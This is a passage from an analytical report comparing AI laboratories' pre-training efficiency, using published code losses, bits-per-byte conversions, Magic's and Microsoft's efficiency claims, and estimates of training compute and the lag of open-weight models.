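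Another problem is that the AECI contains mostly tasks that a computer or another language model can grade, and such tasks also suit reinforcement learning. METR is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader work with vaguer goals. Naam argues that benchmarks generally favour clear-cut tasks over the messy work people actually do, and that Anthropic has released less detailed data on messy work than OpenAI has. But METR points out that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in the models' real-world impact.

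Losses like those OpenAI published would avoid most of these problems, and two models built on the same pre-training run would count once. METR saw Anthropic's internal measures of pre-training strength and efficiency, but the public hasn't, so it can't tell whether the company's base models improved as suddenly as its benchmark scores did.

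## How the laboratories compare

Comparing laboratories with each other is harder than comparing one laboratory with its own past. OpenAI's losses are measured on its own code, so they can't be compared directly with a rival's loss on other code. A fair comparison requires testing base models rather than finished products, using the same text and a measure that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and knowing how much compute was used to train each model. Public data rarely meet all these conditions, so most of the evidence is companies' claims about themselves.

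### Bits per byte

Laboratories with different tokenizers can compare losses by converting them to bits per byte. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and one character of English or code usually takes one byte. The conversion spreads the model's total loss over the bytes of the text instead of its tokens:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

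Dividing by ln 2 turns natural logarithms into bits. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.8 per token with tokens that average four bytes, and another has a loss of 1.0 with tokens that average five. Both score 0.29 bits per byte, so they predict the text equally well even though the second has a higher loss per token. The score also shows how far a model could compress the text. At 0.29 bits per byte, a file would shrink to less than 4% of its original size.

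This measure corrects for the tokenizer but not for the choice of text, and a model that has seen the test text in training will score too well. To guard against this, the start-up Magic, in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), tested models on its own code, private code acquired from other start-ups, recent research papers with few citations, and worked solutions to private mathematics problems. It dropped any test document that shared a 96-character passage with its training data, but it couldn't do the same for other developers' models. It also found that some software for running open models computed their probabilities incorrectly.

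Magic's results show why finished models are a poor guide to pre-training, at least for mathematics. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra predicted the mathematics solutions better than the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 0.619 bits per byte against 0.678, with about two-thirds as much training compute. But when Magic gave the finished models competition problems, Nemotron solved 27% and DeepSeek 65%. Magic suggests that Nvidia's post-training was weaker.

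### Microsoft's model on OpenAI's test

Microsoft provided the most direct comparison in November 2026, soon after OpenAI published its losses. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's held-out code and got a loss of 0.819. Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so the two companies' losses can be compared directly. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said the result was close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. By then OpenAI had reached 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

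Suleyman told employees in October that Microsoft's base model was stronger than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had been trained with a quarter of the compute, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, which cites Business Insider. Neither company has published its model's training compute. Suleyman said he was relying on Microsoft's technical information about OpenAI's models, which puts Microsoft in a better position than most to compare them, but it has an interest in the result. By November, when Microsoft reported a score on OpenAI's test, the claim had weakened from "stronger" to "in the same ballpark".

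If the losses are equal, Microsoft's recipe has a compute-equivalent gain of 4x over the one OpenAI used for that model. Small differences in loss would hardly change this estimate. With the scaling exponent of 0.15 used earlier, a difference of 0.005 would change it by about 8% if the irreducible loss is 0.4, and by 17% if it is 0.6.

Outsiders can roughly check the size of the run. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft trained a model it calls MAI-Base-2, apparently the same one, on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days in August and September. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them for each token. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 20% to 40% of that speed, the run would have taken about 3 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At four times as much, OpenAI's model would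 have taken 1 to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

According to leaked data cited by Transformer, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 older Nvidia chips for 90 to 100 days. The same arithmetic gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that run. On these figures, GPT-5.6 Sol's base model used five to ten times as much compute. If so, the extra compute explains a good part of the fall in OpenAI's loss between the two models.

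A fourfold advantage at one point in time doesn't show that Microsoft is improving faster than OpenAI. Microsoft's run also came later. Its chief executive was comparing a Microsoft product with GPT-5.6 in July, before the run began. If Microsoft's recipe was six months newer and methods improve 3x a year, the difference in age accounts for 1.7x of the 4x. Microsoft also has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032, so it may have started from some of OpenAI's methods. Calculating Microsoft's own rate of improvement would require the compute of an earlier Microsoft base model and its loss on the same test.

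The choice of text could favour OpenAI. If OpenAI trains its models on other parts of its codebase, they will be adapted to its programmers' habits, and Microsoft's model presumably won't be. Microsoft's model might then be better on code that neither company wrote.

Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to publish their losses too. Anthropic may have a legal reason to wait, because it had recently gone public and a quiet period restricted what it could disclose until 14 December. Mowshowitz doesn't mind if companies' scores aren't comparable at first, since he cares most about how each company's loss changes from one model to the next. Estimating each company's rate of improvement also requires knowing that change.

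### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Nvidia

Developers of open-weight models often publish their parameter and token counts, so anyone can calculate the training compute. Magic did this for four base models and measured them all on the same text. It then fitted a scaling law to its own models and calculated how much less compute its recipe would need to match each one.

| Base model | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per active parameter | Magic's claimed advantage on code | On research papers | On mathematics solutions |
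|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,400 | 29× | 24× | 72× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 680 | 48× | 45× | 127× |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 490 | 31× | 41× | 58× |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 47× | 35× | 15× |

A smaller advantage for Magic means that the other developer's recipe is more efficient. Dividing Magic's advantage over one model by its advantage over another compares those two models' developers, and any error that inflates all of Magic's figures by the same factor cancels out. On code, Magic's advantage is 48x over DeepSeek V4 Pro and 31x over Kimi K2, so Kimi K2 comes out 1.5x as efficient as DeepSeek V4 Pro. On research papers, the gap is only 1.1x.

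The two DeepSeek models differ by 1.7x to 1.9x, even though one company developed both. A gap of less than 2x between companies is therefore weak evidence that one has better algorithms. The gap is much larger in mathematics, where Nemotron is 8.5x as efficient as DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the two models are almost equal on code, so Nvidia's choice of training data is a more likely explanation than a better general method. The solutions also came from Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, whose style may be easier for some models to predict.

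Magic's advantage over the others also varies with the subject. Its advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro is 120x on computer science papers and 21x on mathematics papers. Magic deliberately favours text about coding and AI research over subjects such as local news and sport. Two of its test sets closely match what it wants its model to be good at, which makes its recipe look better than it is. The open models were also trained on far more than 20 tokens per active parameter, which probably exaggerates Magic's advantage further.

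Microsoft makes a more modest claim, that its pre-training is 4 to 12 times as efficient in FLOP as that of the same DeepSeek model, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*. Suleyman told employees that Microsoft's model used "12 times less computation" than DeepSeek. That figure makes sense only as an estimate of the compute DeepSeek would need to match Microsoft's result, because Microsoft's run used nearly three times as much total compute as DeepSeek V4 Pro, even if its chips ran at only 20% of capacity.

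Magic also credits Kimi K3 with a gain of 2.5x over Kimi K2, and Meta's Muse Spark with 3.3x, but doesn't explain how it got these figures. Together, the claims give a rough common scale:

| Recipe | Times as efficient as DeepSeek V4 Pro | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.1× to 2.2× | Magic's tests |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7× to 1.9× | Magic's tests |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.0× to 8.5× | Magic's tests |
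| Kimi K3 | 2.7× to 5.5× | Magic's figure relative to Kimi K2 |
| Muse Spark | 3.6× to 7.2× | Magic's figure relative to Kimi K2 |
| MAI-2 Base | 4× to 12× | Microsoft's claim |
| Base model of GPT-5.6 Sol | 1× to 3× | Microsoft's claims about DeepSeek and OpenAI |
| Magic's latest | 45× to 127× | Magic's claim |

The range for OpenAI is surprisingly low. It comes from dividing Microsoft's claimed advantage over DeepSeek by its claimed advantage over OpenAI, which assumes that both advantages hold on the same text. If Suleyman overstated Microsoft's lead over OpenAI, OpenAI is further ahead of DeepSeek than this estimate. If Microsoft's lead were 2x instead of 4x, for example, OpenAI's range would be 2x to 6x.

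Apart from Magic's own result, the claims imply that recipes differ in efficiency by at most about 12x, and mostly by much less. A fourfold gap equals about 15 months of progress at 3x a year. If Magic's result is right, Magic, a small start-up, is well ahead of Microsoft. The hosting company Fireworks checked the open models' scores for Magic, but Magic is the only source for the losses of its own model, which it had not released.

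### How fast individual companies say they have improved

Some companies also compare their new recipe with their own earlier one, which does give a rate of progress. Meta says it rebuilt its pre-training over nine months and that Muse Spark's recipe reaches the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute". Muse Spark came out in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026), a year after Maverick. Taken literally, this is progress of more than 10x a year, far above the original 3x.

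Meta got the figure by fitting a scaling law to a series of small models. This is a sensible way to compare recipes, but it assumes that the gains last in large models, and Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones. The gain also includes the effect of better data. Nobody outside Meta can separate the causes, because the company did not disclose Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture, or training data and methods, according to *Life After Llama*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

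Meta also appears to have started from behind. If Muse Spark is 10x as efficient as Maverick and 3.3x as efficient as Kimi K2, then Kimi K2 was already about 3x as efficient as Maverick when Moonshot released it in July 2025, only three months after Maverick. About 3x of Meta's 10x gain would therefore have been catching up with what another developer could already do. This split is approximate because the two comparisons may use different tests.

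Magic reports an even faster improvement from a weaker start. Its September 2026 recipe was 505x as efficient as its late-2024 recipe, a gain of roughly 30x a year. In early 2026, Magic's recipe was 1.9x as efficient as that late-2024 baseline, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's was 5.6x as efficient and Nemotron's 24x. By July, Magic's recipe had improved another 11x and was about level with Nemotron's, so its progress up to then was mostly catch-up.

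The remaining 24x came in two months, and catch-up with open models can't explain it. Magic attributes its progress to tens of changes to its architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. It keeps a change if tests on three models, spanning a hundredfold range of compute, suggest it will help at larger scale. The gains may have accumulated over a longer period before the September run combined them, but 24x in two months is too extreme to accept without outside confirmation.

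Moonshot's gain looks more ordinary. The 2.5x gain from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 took at most 14 months, which is at least 2.2x a year. The best evidence for Alibaba is Scher's comparison of two Qwen models, but one hand-picked pair can't show that Alibaba improves faster than its rivals.

Meta and Magic have the highest yearly rates of improvement, and both started behind. A laboratory that already has one of the best recipes probably improves at a rate closer to Moonshot's than to theirs, though Moonshot itself could copy from others.

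### xAI and Google

xAI may have used large amounts of compute to make up for weaker algorithms. Greenblatt wrote in *What's going on with AI progress and trends* in May 2025 that Grok 3 probably had somewhat worse algorithms than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Grok 3 had one of the largest pre-training runs then known, but it didn't seem much better than models trained with far less compute. The compute estimates for Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and for Grok 4 and GPT-5, also suggest that xAI's algorithms were weaker.

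These comparisons use finished models, so xAI's weaker results could come from its post-training. Greenblatt also gives reasons why Grok 3 might look less efficient than xAI's algorithms were. The model seemed too small for its training compute, probably because xAI wanted it to be cheap to run and to train further with reinforcement learning. Public reports may also have overstated that compute. xAI plausibly had weaker algorithms in 2025, but the evidence doesn't show how much weaker, and it is little help in judging xAI's current recipe.

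More recently, xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has been selling computing capacity worth $26 billion a year to Anthropic and Google, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. A company that sells so much capacity to rivals is probably not short of chips, so if its models still trail theirs, a lack of compute is unlikely to be the main reason.

The evidence is thinnest for Google. According to Hindustan Times, no such figures were available from other laboratories when OpenAI published its losses. SemiAnalysis writes that Google attracted brief attention with Gemini 3 Pro and then faded, and that Gemini 3.5 Pro was weaker than Anthropic's Opus models at coding. These judgements of finished products don't show that Google's pre-training has fallen behind, because a disappointing product can be built on a strong base model, as with Nemotron.

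### The reported stall at OpenAI

In late 2024, news reports claimed that companies were no longer getting enough benefit from larger pre-training runs. GPT-4.5's poor reception the following February and GPT-5's smaller pre-training run seemed to confirm this. Some people blamed a shortage of good text. Greenblatt pointed out that the evidence also fitted a simpler explanation, that more training on text of reasonable quality brings only small gains. Transformer reported that Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, disagreed with the pessimists and wrote that "pre-training isn't dead".

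The losses of OpenAI's models confirm that the base models behind its main products stopped improving, unless the change of tokenizer hid some progress. Mowshowitz concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

But the losses show that pre-training had not stopped working. GPT-4.5 predicted code better than its smaller contemporaries, so more compute still helped, even if customers noticed little benefit. Losses then fell quickly in 2026, so McGrew was right on this point.

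It is unclear whether rivals' pre-training advanced while OpenAI's stood still. Josh You believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. If so, the reason could be Anthropic's better pre-training, data or post-training. Anthropic's pre-training losses from those years would settle the question. The policy researcher Nathan Calvin strongly suspects that METR's unredacted report contains them, but he has no inside information.

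### Why laboratories might differ

The timing of large runs can create a gap even between equally good research teams. A laboratory fixes most of its recipe when a run starts, and the resulting base model may stay in use for a year or more. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a team that has just trained a model will appear to be 3x ahead of one that trained its model a year ago. Greenblatt expects fast algorithmic progress to make companies prefer shorter runs, because discoveries made during a run come too late to be included.

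Limited chip supply lengthens the gaps between large training runs. In You's estimate, a laboratory that released a model with 100 times more compute than the last every two years would have to grow its capacity tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. Releasing one every three years would still require about fivefold growth each year.

A laboratory can also choose to prioritize work other than pre-training. OpenAI used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1. Greenblatt guesses that o3's reinforcement learning used about as much compute as GPT-4's pre-training. Researchers and chips assigned to reinforcement learning aren't available for pre-training, so OpenAI's flat losses in those years may reflect its priorities more than its ability. Those priorities and the timing of its runs explain the stall better than a loss of skill would, because OpenAI's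 pre-training recovered as soon as it released new base models.

Better data could also produce a gap, and companies rarely report its effect separately. Meta, Magic and Microsoft all combine changes to data and algorithms when they explain their improvements. In *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1*, a post about an earlier model, Microsoft AI (2026) says it trained that model without distilling other companies' models. If the same is true of MAI-2 Base, its fourfold advantage can't have come from training on OpenAI's outputs, although it may have come from better-filtered text.

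Secrecy should make differences in algorithms last longer, but staff who change employers should shrink them. Greenblatt notes that algorithmic research comes down to a fairly small amount of code or a few ideas, while purchased data don't. An engineer can describe an idea to new colleagues, but a dataset that took thousands of people to write stays with the company that paid for it. If so, advantages in data should last longer than advantages in algorithms. Meta and Magic say they caught up quickly, which also suggests that good methods don't stay exclusive for long.

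### The short lag of open models

Dwarkesh Patel bases his case for the importance of data on the four-month lag of open models behind closed ones. This lag is in capabilities, which depend on compute and post-training as well as on pre-training algorithms, so it doesn't show that open and closed developers have equally good algorithms. If effective compute grows 12x a year, a four-month lag corresponds to a difference of about 2.3x in effective compute.

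The actual difference in training compute is larger than that. DeepSeek V4 Pro used about 10²⁵ FLOP, while Suleyman's claim implies 10 to 20 times as much for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should trail by about 11 months if its algorithms are equally good, and by about 16 months if they are three times worse.

| Follower's compute compared with the leader's | Follower's algorithms | Expected lag |
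|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.3 times worse | 4 months |
| A tenth | Equal | 11 months |
| A tenth | 3 times worse | 16 months |
| A tenth | 4.4 times better | 4 months |

An open developer with a tenth of the compute and a four-month lag would therefore need algorithms more than four times better than the leader's, unless something else closes the gap. Distillation is an obvious way to close some of it, and intensive post-training for popular benchmarks could close more. The best closed laboratories also keep some models unreleased for months, so the lag between released models is shorter than the lag between the laboratories.

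The size of the lag at one date doesn't show whether open or closed developers are improving faster. If the lag stays at four months for several years, both groups are advancing at the same overall pace. Followers who copy the leaders will match their pace even if they discover nothing themselves, so the two groups could progress equally in capabilities and still differ greatly in pre-training research.
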